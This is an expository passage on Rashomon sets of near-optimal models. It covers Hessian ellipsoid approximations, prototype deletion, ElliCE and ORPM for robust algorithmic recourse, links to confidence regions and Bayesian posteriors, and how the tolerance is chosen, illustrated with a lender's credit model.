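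For a test with real users, they added coloured squares to the training photographs of 100 of 200 bird species, a different colour for each, so that the network learned to recognise squares instead of birds. Then they asked people recruited online to delete every prototype that focused on a square. Of the 51 participants, 31 did work that met the study's standards. These 31 deleted 81 prototypes on average and took about 34 minutes, mostly looking at pictures.

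| Method | Computing time | Change in validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoid | 2.1 minutes | −0.5 points |
| Retraining with a penalty on forbidden prototypes (ProtoPDebug) | 93.7 minutes | +0.8 points |
| Zeroing the weights, then retraining the last layer | 8.4 minutes | −0.6 points |
| Zeroing the weights only | 0.0 minutes | −6.4 points |

Donnelly and colleagues emphasise that their method took about a fiftieth of ProtoPDebug's time. It was also four times as fast as retraining only the last layer, which lost about as much accuracy. The comparison with retraining favours retraining, because it counts one retraining per user, while the ellipsoid's time includes every update during the session. Retraining also penalised the deleted prototypes rather than excluding them, and some regained weight, whereas a slice of the ellipsoid keeps their weights at exactly zero.

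The other case was a classifier for skin lesions with 21 prototypes. The researchers wanted to remove ten that duplicated others or didn't focus on the lesion. They could remove nine, which raised test accuracy from 70.4% to 71.0%. For the tenth, the slice was empty, so every last layer in the ellipsoid used that prototype. When they removed it anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9%, so the ellipsoid's prediction was correct for this set of prototypes.

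### What the frozen layers leave out

The warning did not hold for skin-lesion classifiers in general. Donnelly and colleagues later added 25 candidate prototypes, taken from random patches of the training images, and recomputed the ellipsoid. They could then delete all ten unwanted prototypes, along with nine of the new ones that focused on the background, and the resulting model was exactly as accurate as the original. The tenth prototype had seemed indispensable only because the frozen part of the model contained no substitute.

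Freezing, like holding some of the lender's weights fixed, can only narrow the range of what near-optimal models do. If the last-layer ellipsoid contains a model without some prototype, and a check of its true loss confirms that the model is good, then a good model without that prototype exists. If the ellipsoid contains no such model, a network with other features might still perform well without the prototype. Donnelly and colleagues therefore warn that their set is not the full Rashomon set of ProtoPNets, and that earlier results about Rashomon sets may not apply to it.

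A last-layer ellipsoid keeps the features learned from a single set of starting weights, so it may leave out the models that disagree most. In the experiments by Apicella and colleagues described earlier, new starting weights often increased the disagreement among near-optimal networks. At least on tabular data, they also tended to produce networks that relied on different inputs for the same prediction. Training several networks and building an ellipsoid for each would include some of this variation, but the combined set would still cover only the features found in those training runs.

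## Can the ellipsoid guarantee advice that holds for every near-optimal model?

The range formula gives the lowest and highest scores that the models in an ellipsoid assign to one applicant. A lender can use these scores to advise rejected applicants. *Algorithmic recourse* means telling someone what to change so that an automated system decides in their favour next time. The advice is usually a *counterfactual explanation*, the smallest change to their features that would reverse the decision, such as paying off $2,000 of card debt.

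The smallest change takes the applicant only just over the line between rejection and approval. That line may move before they reapply, so they might spend a year following the advice and still be rejected. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which advice stopped working after the owner retrained the model on data from a later period or another region, and others in which retraining on the same data was enough.

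*ElliCE* (Bohdan Turbal, Iryna Voitsitska and Lesia Semenova, NeurIPS 2025) finds changes to an input that lead to a favorable prediction from every model in the Hessian ellipsoid.

### The least favourable model in the ellipsoid

*ElliCE* treats a high score as good. Let x₀ be the applicant's current features and x the features after the change. By the range formula, the lowest score that any model in the ellipsoid gives to x is

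θ̂ᵀx − √(2ε xᵀH⁻¹x).

The advice is the closest x for which even this score reaches the approval threshold t:

minimise ‖x − x₀‖² subject to θ̂ᵀx − √(2ε xᵀH⁻¹x) ≥ t.

The square-root term is a safety margin that is large where the models in the ellipsoid disagree about x. One can also test advice from any other source by inserting the proposed x into the constraint.

The lender's score measures risk, so the least favourable score is the highest one, and she adds the margin instead of subtracting it. Suppose she approves anyone whose predicted probability of default is at most 45%, which means a score of at most −0.2. With her weights of (0.08, 0.06), an applicant who is 5 units above average on both credit use and card debt has a score of 0.7, or a 67% probability of default, so she rejects the application.

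Under her best model, the nearest profile that she would approve is (−2.2, −0.4), 9 units away. But a model in her ε = 0.02 ellipse gives that profile a 52% probability of default. The nearest profile that she would approve under every model in the ellipse is about (−4.5, −4.3), 13.2 units away. Her best model gives it a 35% probability of default, and the least favourable model gives it exactly 45%.

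The second profile is also more balanced. In the first, credit use is much lower than card debt, and her data provide little evidence about how to weigh the two features against each other. By bringing both down to about the same level, the applicant avoids depending on their relative weights.

*ElliCE* searches in two ways. The continuous version moves step by step from x₀ and can produce a profile that nobody has ever had. The *data-supported* version tests everyone in the training data, keeps those whose least favourable score passes, and returns the one closest to x₀. It always recommends a combination of features that a real person had, but in a small data set that person may be far from x₀.

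### Uniqueness, stability and the price of robustness

For linear models, three of the theorems in *ElliCE* follow from the fact that the set of profiles approved by every model in the ellipsoid is convex. If every model approves two profiles, every model also approves the profile halfway between them, because a linear model's score there is the average of its scores for the two.

The first theorem is that the advice is unique. If two approved profiles tied for closest to the applicant, the point halfway between them would also be approved and would be closer. This holds for straight-line distance, but ties are possible with other measures of distance, such as the sum of the changes in each feature.

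An applicant may also want more than one option. Some people can pay off debt more easily than they can raise their income. *Recourse Bench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026) compares methods, several of which are designed to offer a choice of changes.

The second theorem, stability, concerns errors in the applicant's data. If two applicants' profiles differ by a distance δ, their recommended profiles differ by at most δ, because moving each of two points to the nearest point of a convex set never increases the distance between them. The theorem assumes the ellipsoid is fixed, so it does not limit how much the advice changes when the lender refits her model.

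The third is the price of robustness: a larger ε always requires a larger change, except in special cases such as an applicant whom every model already approves. A larger ellipsoid contains all the models in the smaller one and some less favourable ones, so fewer profiles pass. The theorem doesn't give the size of the increase, which can be dramatic. For the lender's applicant it is as follows:

| Tolerance ε | Nearest profile that the whole ellipse approves | Distance |
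|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−2.2, −0.4) | 9.0 |
| 0.005 | (−2.2, −2.0) | 10.1 |
| 0.02 | (−4.5, −4.3) | 13.2 |
| 0.04 | (−29.8, −28.8) | 48.5 |
| 0.045 | none | none |

A typical applicant is only 5 units from the average, so the advice for ε = 0.04 is useless in practice. At a tolerance of about 0.044, the ellipse reaches the model with both weights equal to zero. That model gives everyone a 50% probability of default, so it rejects every applicant, whatever they change. *ElliCE* allows for this by limiting its uniqueness theorem to cases where a solution exists.

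None of these proofs requires the set of models to be an ellipsoid, and the same three results would hold for the true Rashomon set of a logistic regression. The ellipsoid contributes the formula for the least favourable score.

The theorems also apply to the exact solution, while the published algorithm for the continuous version approximates it. The algorithm adds up penalties for a poor score, a poor least favourable score and a large change, follows the gradient of the total, and stops at the first profile that passes, which may not be the nearest. The stability theorem can also fail for the data-supported version, because a tiny change in x₀ may switch the nearest approved person from one side of the applicant to the other.

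### What survives in a neural network

For a neural network, *ElliCE* freezes all the layers except the last and uses an ellipsoid over the last layer's weights. The formula for the least favourable score is the same, with the output of the frozen layers, h(x), in place of x. This score still bounds the score of every model in the ellipsoid, so the guarantee of approval also holds for the applicant's actual features.

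With frozen layers, the best advice may be neither unique nor stable. The approved set is convex in h(x), but the frozen layers can make it nonconvex in x. For example, suppose a network has one input and two ReLU units whose outputs add up to |x|, and approval requires |x| to be at least 1. An applicant at 0 has two equally close options, −1 and 1. If the applicant's value moves from −0.01 to 0.01, the best advice jumps from −1 to 1, a change 100 times as large.

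A larger ε means the applicant has to go further to be approved. *ElliCE* lists this result among those that depend on convexity, because its proof uses uniqueness, but the result holds for an approved set of any shape. The nearest approved profile always lies on the edge of the set, where the least favourable score exactly equals the threshold. A larger ε lowers that score below the threshold, so the profile no longer passes and the applicant needs a more distant one. In practice, the measured distances may not rise steadily with ε, because a gradient search in a neural network can miss the nearest profile.

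### Does robust advice follow the important features?

A fourth theorem, about the direction of the advice, shows that for a fixed length ‖x‖, the safety margin √(2ε xᵀH⁻¹x) is smallest when x lies along the leading eigenvector of H, the stiffest direction. *ElliCE* interprets this to mean that robust advice favours changes to features with a significant impact. The theorem is correct, but this interpretation doesn't follow from it.

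For a logistic regression, the leading eigenvector is roughly the direction in which past applicants vary most, but a feature can vary a lot and have no bearing on the outcome. Suppose the loss has curvatures of 9 and 1 along the weights of two unrelated features, and the best model sets those weights to 0 and 0.5. With ε = 0.02, an applicant at (0, −1) needs a score of at least 0.3 from every model in the ellipsoid. The nearest profile that passes is (0, 1), so the whole change is along the second feature, at right angles to the leading eigenvector. Moving along the first feature would require a smaller margin per unit, but it would not raise the best model's score.

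The other difficulty is that the theorem compares profiles with the same length ‖x‖, which the search does not hold fixed. For standardised features, ‖x‖ is the distance from the average person, but the applicant's effort depends on the change, x − x₀. Two profiles at the same distance from the average can therefore require very different amounts of effort from the same applicant.

Real models also have a constant term, which the published algorithm handles by adding a 1 to the end of every applicant's feature list. Nobody can change that entry, so x can't point in an arbitrary direction. Without a ridge penalty, the squared margin is then a constant plus the squared distance from x to the average past applicant (weighted by p(1−p)). This distance counts for less in directions where applicants vary a lot.

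The margin therefore steers people towards profiles that the lender has seen often, whether or not the features involved are important. This is sensible in itself, and it fits the finding in *ElliCE* that most recommended profiles lie in regions about as densely populated as their surroundings.

### From the ellipsoid to the true set

*ElliCE* guarantees that its advice is "provably valid over this ellipsoid". This guarantee covers the true Rashomon set only if that set doesn't extend beyond the ellipsoid on the side that matters to the applicant.

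In the one-parameter model from earlier, the ellipsoid ran from 1.14 to 3.25 and the true set from 1.27 to 3.43. Advice that works only when θ is below 3.3 passes the ellipsoid test but fails for some near-optimal models. At the lower end, advice that works only when θ is above 1.2 is safe for every near-optimal model but fails the ellipsoid test, so the applicant has to do more than necessary.

One remedy is to enlarge the ellipsoid until it must contain the true set. Doubling the tolerance is enough if the curvature in the true set never falls below half its value at θ̂. For the lender, this means raising ε from 0.02 to 0.04, which increases the distance from 13.2 to 48.5, as the table above shows.

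For a convex loss, she can do better by checking each piece of advice separately. She first uses the ellipsoid to find a profile, then computes that profile's highest risk score under any model in the true Rashomon set. This is a convex optimisation problem of the kind that Skaf and Boyd solve. If the score is low enough, the advice is valid for the whole true set, up to numerical error. If not, she raises ε slightly and tries again. This takes longer than using the formula alone, but she still uses the formula for most of the search.

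This check can't be done for a whole neural network, because nobody knows how to find the near-optimal network least favourable to the advice. Researchers can only generate many good networks and count how many the advice works for.

### How ElliCE performed in its own tests

*ElliCE* reports such tests on nine data sets covering credit, health, reoffending and standard benchmarks, with both logistic regressions and small neural networks. It generates the test models in three ways: retraining from new random starting weights, adding random noise to the trained weights, and pushing the weights in harmful directions until the loss reaches the limit. It keeps only models within a set tolerance. The last two methods start from the original model, so they find only models near it. *Robustness* is the share of recommendations that get a favorable prediction from every test model.

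The results below are for neural networks on the diabetes data, with a tolerance of 10% of the training loss. The average distance of the advice, in standardised units, is in parentheses.

| Method | Retrained | Random noise | Harmful changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ElliCE* | 0.98 (2.15) | 0.99 (3.05) | 0.98 (3.22) |
| T:Rex | 0.94 (2.47) | 0.90 (4.18) | 0.94 (4.18) |
| ROAR | 0.86 (1.86) | 0.40 (1.86) | 0.31 (1.86) |
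| PROPLACE | 0.48 (2.01) | 0.19 (2.01) | 0.08 (2.01) |

T:Rex favours profiles whose scores are stable, while ROAR and PROPLACE guard against bounded changes in the network's parameters. *ElliCE* gave more robust advice than T:Rex and required smaller changes to the profile. The comparison with ROAR is less clear, because ROAR's advice required much smaller changes to the profile than *ElliCE*'s in two of the three tests.

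These numbers are evidence that the ellipsoid has a useful shape, but they don't test whether the theoretical ε is right. The researchers chose each method's settings, including ε, by trying many values on validation data and keeping those that gave the best approval rates. Tuning ε this way can compensate for an ellipsoid that is too small or too large overall.

The method did worse on the COMPAS data. For logistic regression, its average robustness was about 0.50 with a spread of 0.50, which suggests that it succeeded almost completely on some splits of the data and failed on others. The two rival methods were close to 0. For neural networks facing harmful changes, the method scored 0.43, but raising the damping from 0.001 to 0.1 increased this to 0.998. With less damping, the ellipsoid may have contained unrealistic models that made good advice hard to find.

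On the Parkinson's data, the version with more damping scored at least 0.99 against both kinds of altered weights but only 0.61 against retrained networks. T:Rex and ROAR scored 0.58 and 0.59 against retrained networks. A guarantee for the last layer doesn't cover networks whose earlier layers have changed, and *ElliCE* acknowledges that its analysis is local for neural networks.

The formula makes the method fast in most cases. The method computes and inverts the Hessian once, and each later evaluation of the margin takes only a matrix multiplication. For neural networks on the FICO credit data, the data-supported version took 1.8 seconds for a whole validation set, compared with 7 seconds for T:Rex and 242 seconds for a method based on intervals around each weight. On COMPAS, it was 685 times as fast as the interval method.

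The paper's timings include exceptions to its claim that *ElliCE* is consistently faster than the alternatives. For the continuous version with a neural network on the Parkinson's data, *ElliCE* took 112 seconds and T:Rex took 26. With more damping, *ElliCE*'s time fell to 1.4 seconds.

### When the applicant has a limited budget

Those experiments set no limit on how much people might have to change their features to follow the advice. *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity* (Jabbari, 2026) instead sets a maximum distance, the budget, and examines how many people a method can help within it.

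His own method, ORPM, works with a finite list of models. It first weights them equally and finds the change within the budget that gives the lowest weighted loss. It then raises the weight of the models that still score this change badly, and searches again. After 200 rounds (1,000 for one data set), it averages the changes it has found.

For the comparison with *ElliCE*, Jabbari drew 24 logistic regressions from a Hessian ellipsoid, discarding any whose accuracy was too low, and gave them to ORPM. He drew another 50 the same way and withheld them from ORPM. He adapted *ElliCE* to search within the budget for a change that would produce a favorable prediction from every model in the ellipsoid and, if it found one, to shorten it. On each set of drawn models, a recommendation counted as a success only if every model's prediction was favorable.

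| Data and budget | ORPM, seen | ORPM, unseen | *ElliCE*, seen | *ElliCE*, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, 2 | 57% | 35.5% | 5% | 10% |
| German Credit, 5 | 100% | 99% | 25.5% | 27% |
| Polish bankruptcies, 2 | 91.5% | 88% | 33.5% | 39.5% |
| COMPAS, 5 | 94% | 72.5% | 76.5% | 89.5% |
| Give Me Some Credit, 50 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 99% |

On unseen models, ORPM did at least as well as *ElliCE* on four of the six data sets, and *ElliCE* did better on COMPAS and Give Me Some Credit (GMC), a set of American loan records.

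The German Credit results show how much harder it is to find advice that holds for the whole ellipsoid than for a sample of models from it. If models are spread evenly through an ellipsoid with d dimensions, the standard deviation of an applicant's score is the safety margin divided by √(d+2). German Credit has 67 features after encoding, plus a constant term, so d is 68 and the standard deviation is about 12% of the margin. Even the least favourable of 50 random models typically lowers the score by only about 27% of the margin. *ElliCE* therefore has to leave a margin almost four times as large as a test on 50 such models requires, and a budget of 2 or 5 rarely allows that.

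Whether this caution is worthwhile depends on how the lender will choose her next model. If she effectively draws one at random, the extreme models are so unlikely that protecting applicants from them is not worthwhile. But if she chooses a model for another reason, such as to drop a feature that has become expensive to collect, the new model may well be extreme for some applicants, and a random sample of models would not have revealed this.

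GMC shows the opposite risk. Every ORPM recommendation passed on all 24 seen models but failed on at least one of the 50 unseen models. Jabbari doesn't explain this failure. A likely reason is the large budget of 50 standardised units. ORPM maximises the least favourable score, which favours using the whole budget, and that far from the data, small differences in the weights produce large differences in the score. With only 24 models, ORPM can find a direction in which their scores happen to agree but those of other models don't. The ellipsoid formula accounts for disagreement in every direction, and the adapted *ElliCE* shortens the recommended change once it has found one that passes.

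Another of Jabbari's baselines shows even more clearly how advice can be fitted to the models at hand. It finds the smallest change that produces a favorable decision from all 12 seen neural networks. At the budgets he reports, no more than 2% of its recommendations worked for all 50 unseen networks, because a recommendation with no margin fails if even one new network requires a slightly larger change.

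Both samples in the comparison with *ElliCE* come from a Hessian ellipsoid, so Jabbari's experiment can't show whether the ellipsoid resembles the true Rashomon set. He also included only applicants whom at least half of the seen models had rejected, which may be why *ElliCE* often did slightly better on the 50 unseen models than on the 24 seen ones.

Jabbari also measured how much of the difficulty comes from the models rather than the methods, using 24 linear models on German Credit with a budget of 2. On average, 92.5% of people had some change that would satisfy a given model. For 64.4%, every model could be satisfied, though possibly by a different change for each. Only 57.2% had a single change that satisfied all 24 models. ORPM found one for nearly all of these people, and no method could have found one for the other 43%.

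### When the data change too

When a lender retrains on new data, the loss changes, and the new best model may be outside the old Rashomon set. Advice that works for every model in the old set is then not guaranteed to work for the new one.

In one test in *ElliCE*, the researchers split each data set in two, computed the advice from one part and trained the test models on the other. The method did as well as its rivals or better. But the researchers had shuffled the data before splitting it, so the two parts probably follow the same pattern, and the test is closer to drawing a new sample than to a change in the population.

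Ahmed and colleagues ran a harder test on 27 methods, which did not include *ElliCE*. They computed advice from a model trained on German Credit and checked it against a model trained on a related data set, South German Credit. With neural networks, T:Rex's success rate fell from 100% to 70% and ROAR's from 90% to 68%. In separate tests on COMPAS, ROAR's advice also required changing all seven features, which few people could do.

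The advice can also change the data. In an example from König and colleagues, a company screening job applicants finds that good programmers tend to be active on GitHub, a site for sharing code. If the company advises rejected applicants to be more active there, many will use tools that generate activity automatically. The activity then no longer indicates skill, so the retrained model no longer uses it, and the company rejects the same people again. Recommending a master's degree is safer, because studying for one makes the applicant a better programmer.

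König and colleagues simulated this with a model of college admissions. After they retrained on data that included applicants who had followed the advice, those applicants' acceptance rate fell by nearly 80% when the advice came from ordinary counterfactual explanations. It didn't change when the advice came from a method that recommends only actions that improve the outcome itself.

*ElliCE* gives the example of a rejected applicant in the German Credit data who wanted to borrow 10,127 marks over 48 months. The closest robust advice included waiting until age 54, ten years later. When age and other features that the applicant couldn't change were held fixed, the new advice was to borrow about 7,073 marks over 35 months and to register a telephone. A smaller loan is easier to repay, but registering a telephone probably doesn't help a borrower repay. If many applicants registered one, a retrained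 model could stop rewarding it, even if all of today's near-optimal models would approve the applicant.

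## Does lying inside the ellipsoid make a model plausible?

*ElliCE* looks for advice that works under every model in the ellipsoid, including some very odd ones. A model can fit nearly as well as the best one and still be very improbable given the data, so lying inside the ellipsoid doesn't show that a model could well be the true one. Nor does it show that the lender might get that model when she next retrains, because her software may never produce it, even if it is quite probable.

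### When a Rashomon set is a confidence region

Skaf and Boyd remark that, for some losses, one can read a near-optimal set as a confidence set. The logarithmic loss allows this reading because a model with average loss L gives all n outcomes together a probability of e^(−nL), called its *likelihood*. Since n multiplies the loss, a small difference in average loss can change the likelihood greatly. With 1,000 applicants, a model whose average loss is 0.02 above the best model's has a likelihood smaller by a factor of e^20, or almost 500 million.

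A 95% *confidence region* comes from a procedure that captures the true parameters in 95% of samples. By a theorem that Samuel Wilks proved in 1938, if the model is correct and the sample is large, the quantity

2n(L(θ_true) − L(θ̂))

approximately follows the χ² distribution with d degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of a sum of d squared standard normal variables. For two parameters, it is below 5.99 in 95% of samples. The set of all θ that pass this test is a Rashomon set with tolerance

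ε = χ²/(2n),

which is 0.0030 for two parameters and 1,000 cases.

The lender's tolerance of 0.02 is almost seven times as large. For two parameters and n applicants, a tolerance of ε gives a confidence region with level 1 − e^(−nε). With 1,000 applicants, her set therefore has a level two parts in a billion below 100%. With 150 applicants, the same tolerance would give a 95% region.

Coker, Rudin and King (2018), in *A Theory of Statistical Inference for Ensuring the Robustness of Scientific Results*, worked out the case of a single quantity, such as one regression weight. Their *tethered hacking interval* is the range of that quantity over all models whose loss is below a ceiling. They show that with this loss it equals a *profile likelihood* confidence interval, for which one fixes the weight at each possible value and refits all the others. This is the range of a weight when the other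 weights are free to adjust. The χ² distribution now has one degree of freedom, because only one quantity is of interest, and its 95% point is 3.84. (Their general statement gives a different number of degrees of freedom, but their regression example uses one.)

| Weight | Range for ε = 0.02 | 95% interval, 1,000 applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Credit use | −0.069 to 0.229 | 0.034 to 0.126 |
| Card debt | −0.089 to 0.209 | 0.014 to 0.106 |

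Dropping card debt and refitting adds 0.0032 to the loss, well within her tolerance. Multiplying this increase by 2n gives 6.5, and a value that large would occur in only about 1% of samples if debt had no effect after accounting for credit use. The model without card debt is therefore near-optimal but implausible. With 100 applicants, the same increase would give 0.65, and she would have no reason to doubt the simpler model. Whether she can tell if card debt matters therefore depends on how much data she has as well as how soft the direction is.

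### The Laplace approximation

A confidence region doesn't assign probabilities to models. For that, Bayesian statistics needs a *prior*, a distribution that describes what the analyst believed before seeing the data. The *posterior* is then proportional to the prior times the likelihood e^(−nL(θ)). If we replace L with its quadratic approximation and treat the prior as roughly constant near θ̂, the posterior is proportional to

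e^(−(n/2)(θ−θ̂)ᵀH(θ−θ̂)).

This is a Gaussian distribution with mean θ̂ and covariance H⁻¹/n, known as the *Laplace approximation*. Its standard deviation along the i-th axis is 1/√(nλᵢ), so it has the same axes and proportions as the Hessian ellipsoid, but its size depends on the number of cases n instead of ε.

For a model drawn from this Gaussian, the extra loss is the sum of the squares of d standard normal variables, divided by 2n. Its average is d/(2n).

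| Parameters | Cases | Average extra loss | ε for a 95% region | Posterior probability within ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.030 | 86% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.0030 | all but 2 parts in a billion |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.062 | about 1 part in 80 million |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.0062 | practically all |

The third row reverses the lender's situation. With 100 parameters and 1,000 cases, θ̂ fits so much of the sample's noise that the true parameters would typically have an extra loss of about 0.05. A tolerance of 0.02 would exclude them, along with almost every other plausible model. (With only ten cases per parameter, these approximations are rough, but the direction of the effect is clear.)

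The prior matters most in soft directions, where the data provide little information. A ridge penalty of (μ/2)‖θ‖² on the average loss acts like a Gaussian prior on each weight with standard deviation 1/√(nμ), which is 1 for μ = 0.001 and 1,000 cases. An analyst who chose μ only to improve predictions may not believe that the weights follow this prior. The same is true of damping in neural networks. With 1,000 cases, α = 0.1 corresponds to a prior standard deviation of 0.1, and along a flat direction the posterior is the same as this prior.

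### Wald and likelihood-ratio regions

Statisticians have other names for the ellipsoid and the true Rashomon set. When ε = χ²/(2n), the ellipsoid is the *Wald* confidence region and the true set is the *likelihood-ratio* region. Regression software usually prints Wald intervals.

In the one-parameter repayment model, changing the parameter from θ to the probability moved the ellipsoid but not the true set. Wald intervals therefore depend on the choice of parameter, unlike likelihood-ratio intervals. The tolerance of 0.05 in that example corresponds to a 95% interval with about 38 applicants.

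With about 3,800 applicants, ε falls to 0.0005 and the two kinds of interval almost coincide. A statistical tolerance shrinks as the data grow, so the ellipsoid becomes more accurate. With a fixed tolerance, extra data don't improve the approximation.

### If the model is wrong

So far we have assumed that some θ gives the correct probabilities, but usually none does. In that case, θ̂ still approaches the best available parameters θ* as the sample grows, but H⁻¹/n no longer describes how much θ̂ varies from sample to sample.

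To find the correct spread, take the gradient of each case's loss at θ*. Over the whole population these gradients average to zero. In a sample of n cases their average, g, differs slightly from zero and has covariance J/n, where J is the covariance matrix of the gradients of single cases (a different J from the unit-conversion matrix used earlier). A Newton step from θ* gives the minimiser for the sample:

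θ̂ ≈ θ* − H⁻¹g.

Multiplying g by H⁻¹ multiplies its covariance by H⁻¹ on both sides, so the covariance of θ̂ is

H⁻¹JH⁻¹/n.

In logistic regression, one case's gradient is (p − y)x, so J is the average of (y − p)²xxᵀ, while H is the average of p(1−p)xxᵀ. If the predicted probabilities are right, (y − p)² averages p(1−p), J equals H, and the formula reduces to H⁻¹/n. Suppose instead that the model predicts 10% for a group whose true default rate is 30%. Then (y − p)² averages 0.25, while p(1−p) is only 0.09. For a prediction of 50%, both are 0.25 whatever the true rate. The lender's model is unsure about most applicants, so this error would barely affect her, but it can be serious for a confident model.

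The directions of the axes can change as well as their lengths. Suppose the lender also predicts how much money she will lose on each loan, using two features and minimising half the average squared error. Her applicants are split equally among four groups, with features (2, 1), (−2, −1), (2, −1) and (−2, 1). Under the model, the errors have variance 1 in every group, but the true variance is 1.8 in the first two groups, where the features have the same sign, and 0.2 in the other two.

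| | H⁻¹ | H⁻¹JH⁻¹ |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix | [[0.25, 0], [0, 1]] | [[0.25, 0.4], [0.4, 1]] |
| Direction of the long axis | second weight | 23° away from it |
| Long axis ÷ short axis | 2 | 3.9 |
| n × variance of the prediction for (2, 1) | 2 | 3.6 |
| n × variance of the prediction for (2, −1) | 2 | 0.4 |

If she refitted the model to many new samples, her predictions for (2, 1) would spread three times as widely as those for (2, −1), but the Hessian ellipsoid gives both the same range. Because the loss is quadratic, the ellipsoid has exactly the same shape as the Rashomon set, but that shape differs from the spread of models she would get by refitting.

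This may be one reason the bootstrap ellipsoid did worse than the Hessian ellipsoid in Zhong and colleagues' tests on additive models. Refitting to resampled data estimates H⁻¹JH⁻¹/n, but the tests measured how well each ellipsoid matched the near-optimal set.

### How much of the set does retraining reach?

Researchers often retrain on the same data with a new random seed. For a strictly convex loss, every run ends at the same θ̂, so retraining reveals nothing about the rest of the Rashomon set. For neural networks, runs end at different parameters, but the evidence suggests these runs cover only part of the set.

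An appendix to *ElliCE* reports that retrained models are often a smaller and less diverse part of the near-optimal set. On the FICO credit data, advice from the rival method T:Rex worked for all retrained networks in 83% of cases, but for all networks with randomly perturbed weights in only 1%, and for all those with adversarially perturbed weights in none. The adversarial method deliberately finds models at the edge of the set, whereas retraining tries to minimise the loss. Still, retrained networks aren't always the easier test, as the results on the Parkinson's data showed.

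Apicella and colleagues also warn that their pools of 100 networks contain only the near-optimal models that their training procedures can reach. They checked whether 100 was enough by resampling the pools. The estimated share of networks within the tolerance had a typical standard deviation of 0.097 with 10 networks and 0.032 with 100. They therefore estimated this share fairly precisely for the networks that training produces, but resampling those networks can't show how much of the Rashomon set training doesn't reach.

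According to *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024), any measurement on a sample of near-optimal models underestimates the true predictive multiplicity. This is true for measures such as ambiguity, which cannot decrease as models are added. But a sample of mostly extreme models would overstate the average disagreement between two models.

Even a very limited change in training can affect many people. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 50 networks for each combination of medical image data set and architecture, varying only the random starting weights of the last layer. The share of images on which the 50 networks did not all agree ranged from 1.2% for one set of blood cell images to 50% for one set of breast ultrasounds. If 45 of 50 networks diagnose a tumour,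 then the training procedure leads to that diagnosis for about 90% of random starting weights, but the probability that the patient has a tumour may not be 90%.

### Choosing the tolerance

*Model Selection and Averaging* (2026) mentions setting ε either by how much extra risk is acceptable in practice or by whether the data can distinguish the models. These can give very different tolerances because only the second depends on sample size.

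Lockfisch and colleagues chose statistical distinguishability as their criterion, and contrast it with ad hoc thresholds such as a 1% tolerance on the loss. They took the most accurate of the 50 networks as a reference and calculated the smallest drop in accuracy that a test at the 5% level would detect. Of the 1,000 networks in their main experiments, all but two were indistinguishable from the best by this criterion. But accuracy on one set of breast ultrasounds differed by up to 16% between networks. A test on few cases can't detect even large gaps, so two models may be indistinguishable because they are equally good, or only because nobody has tested them on enough cases. If a model gets 90 out of 100 cases right, the exact 95% interval for its true accuracy runs from 82% to 95%. For 9,000 out of 10,000, it runs from 89.4% to 90.6%.

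For users who don't know what tolerance they need, *ElliCE* suggests starting with a 10% increase in loss, or with the tolerance that captures models within 5% of the original model's accuracy. The 10% rule is too loose for the lender, whose lowest loss is 0.64. It would allow a loss of up to 0.704, and predicting 50% for everybody gives a loss of 0.693, so a model that ignores its inputs would count as near-optimal.

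Her conclusions about which features she can drop depend heavily on ε:

| Tolerance | Origin | Features she can drop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0030 | 95% region, 1,000 applicants | neither |
| 0.0064 | 1% of the lowest loss | either one |
| 0.02 | her own choice | either one |
| 0.030 | 95% region, 100 applicants | either one |
| 0.064 | 10% of the lowest loss | both |

Comparing ε with the features' contribution is more informative. The features reduce the loss by 0.053, from 0.693 to 0.64, so with a tolerance of 0.02 she can accept a model that loses more than a third of that improvement.

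Other tolerances are chosen for particular purposes. *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning* (2025) uses near-optimal models as a committee to help decide which cases to label next. In one example, the average test accuracy of the committee's members rose until ε reached 0.016 and then fell, so the paper recommends that value or a slightly larger one. This is a sensible way to choose ε for a committee, but it doesn't test whether any particular member is plausible.

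The tolerance occasionally follows from the problem. Skaf and Boyd estimated 50 unknown quantities from 50 noisy measurements, knowing only that the noise vector had length at most 5. If the loss is the length of the vector of errors, the set of models with a loss of at most 5 is exactly the set of values that could be true, with no probabilities involved. In their example, the best-fitting estimate was 1.78 from the truth, while an estimate near the centre of the set was 1.40 away.

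If there is no natural value for the tolerance, an analyst can instead report the tolerance at which a conclusion fails. Coker and colleagues did this for a data set of 40 winged aphids with 19 measurements each, where the task was to pick the four measurements that best preserve the information in all 19. Their loss runs from 0 to 100. At an extra loss of 0.59, some acceptable set of four shares no measurement with the best four, so a claim that one particular measurement is essential would already fail at this very small tolerance. At 1.66, each of the 19 measurements appears in at least one acceptable set. At 7.65, which is how much the choices of 14 published methods differed in loss, over 92% of the 3,876 possible sets are acceptable.

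Some results look insensitive to ε only because they come from a finite pool of models. Apicella and colleagues varied the tolerance from 0.001 to 0.03 and found that ambiguity on colour photographs levelled off at moderate values. But their pool held only 100 networks, and once all of them qualify, a larger tolerance adds no more. On their images of clothing, nearly the whole pool qualified even at small tolerances. The true Rashomon set keeps growing as ε increases, and disagreement within it may grow too.

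### A random member of the ellipsoid is not a typical model

Drawing models uniformly from the ellipsoid gives a misleading picture of near-optimal models when there are many parameters, because almost all the volume is close to the surface. With d parameters, the share of the volume within 90% of the distance from the center to the surface is 0.9^d, and the average draw uses up d/(d+2) of the tolerance.

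| Parameters | Volume within 90% of the radius | Average share of the tolerance used |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 50% |
| 20 | 12% | 91% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 98% |

According to *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, the same effect should occur in its lists of predictions. As the number of people grows, the error of a randomly drawn list approaches the maximum allowed, because far more lists have many errors than few.

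The posterior also concentrates in a thin shell when there are many parameters, but the location of that shell depends on the data. With 100 parameters and 100,000 cases, plausible models have an extra loss of about 0.0005, while uniform draws with ε = 0.02 have about 0.0196, almost 40 times as much. With only 1,000 cases, plausible models have an extra loss of about 0.05, so every uniform draw fits better than they do.

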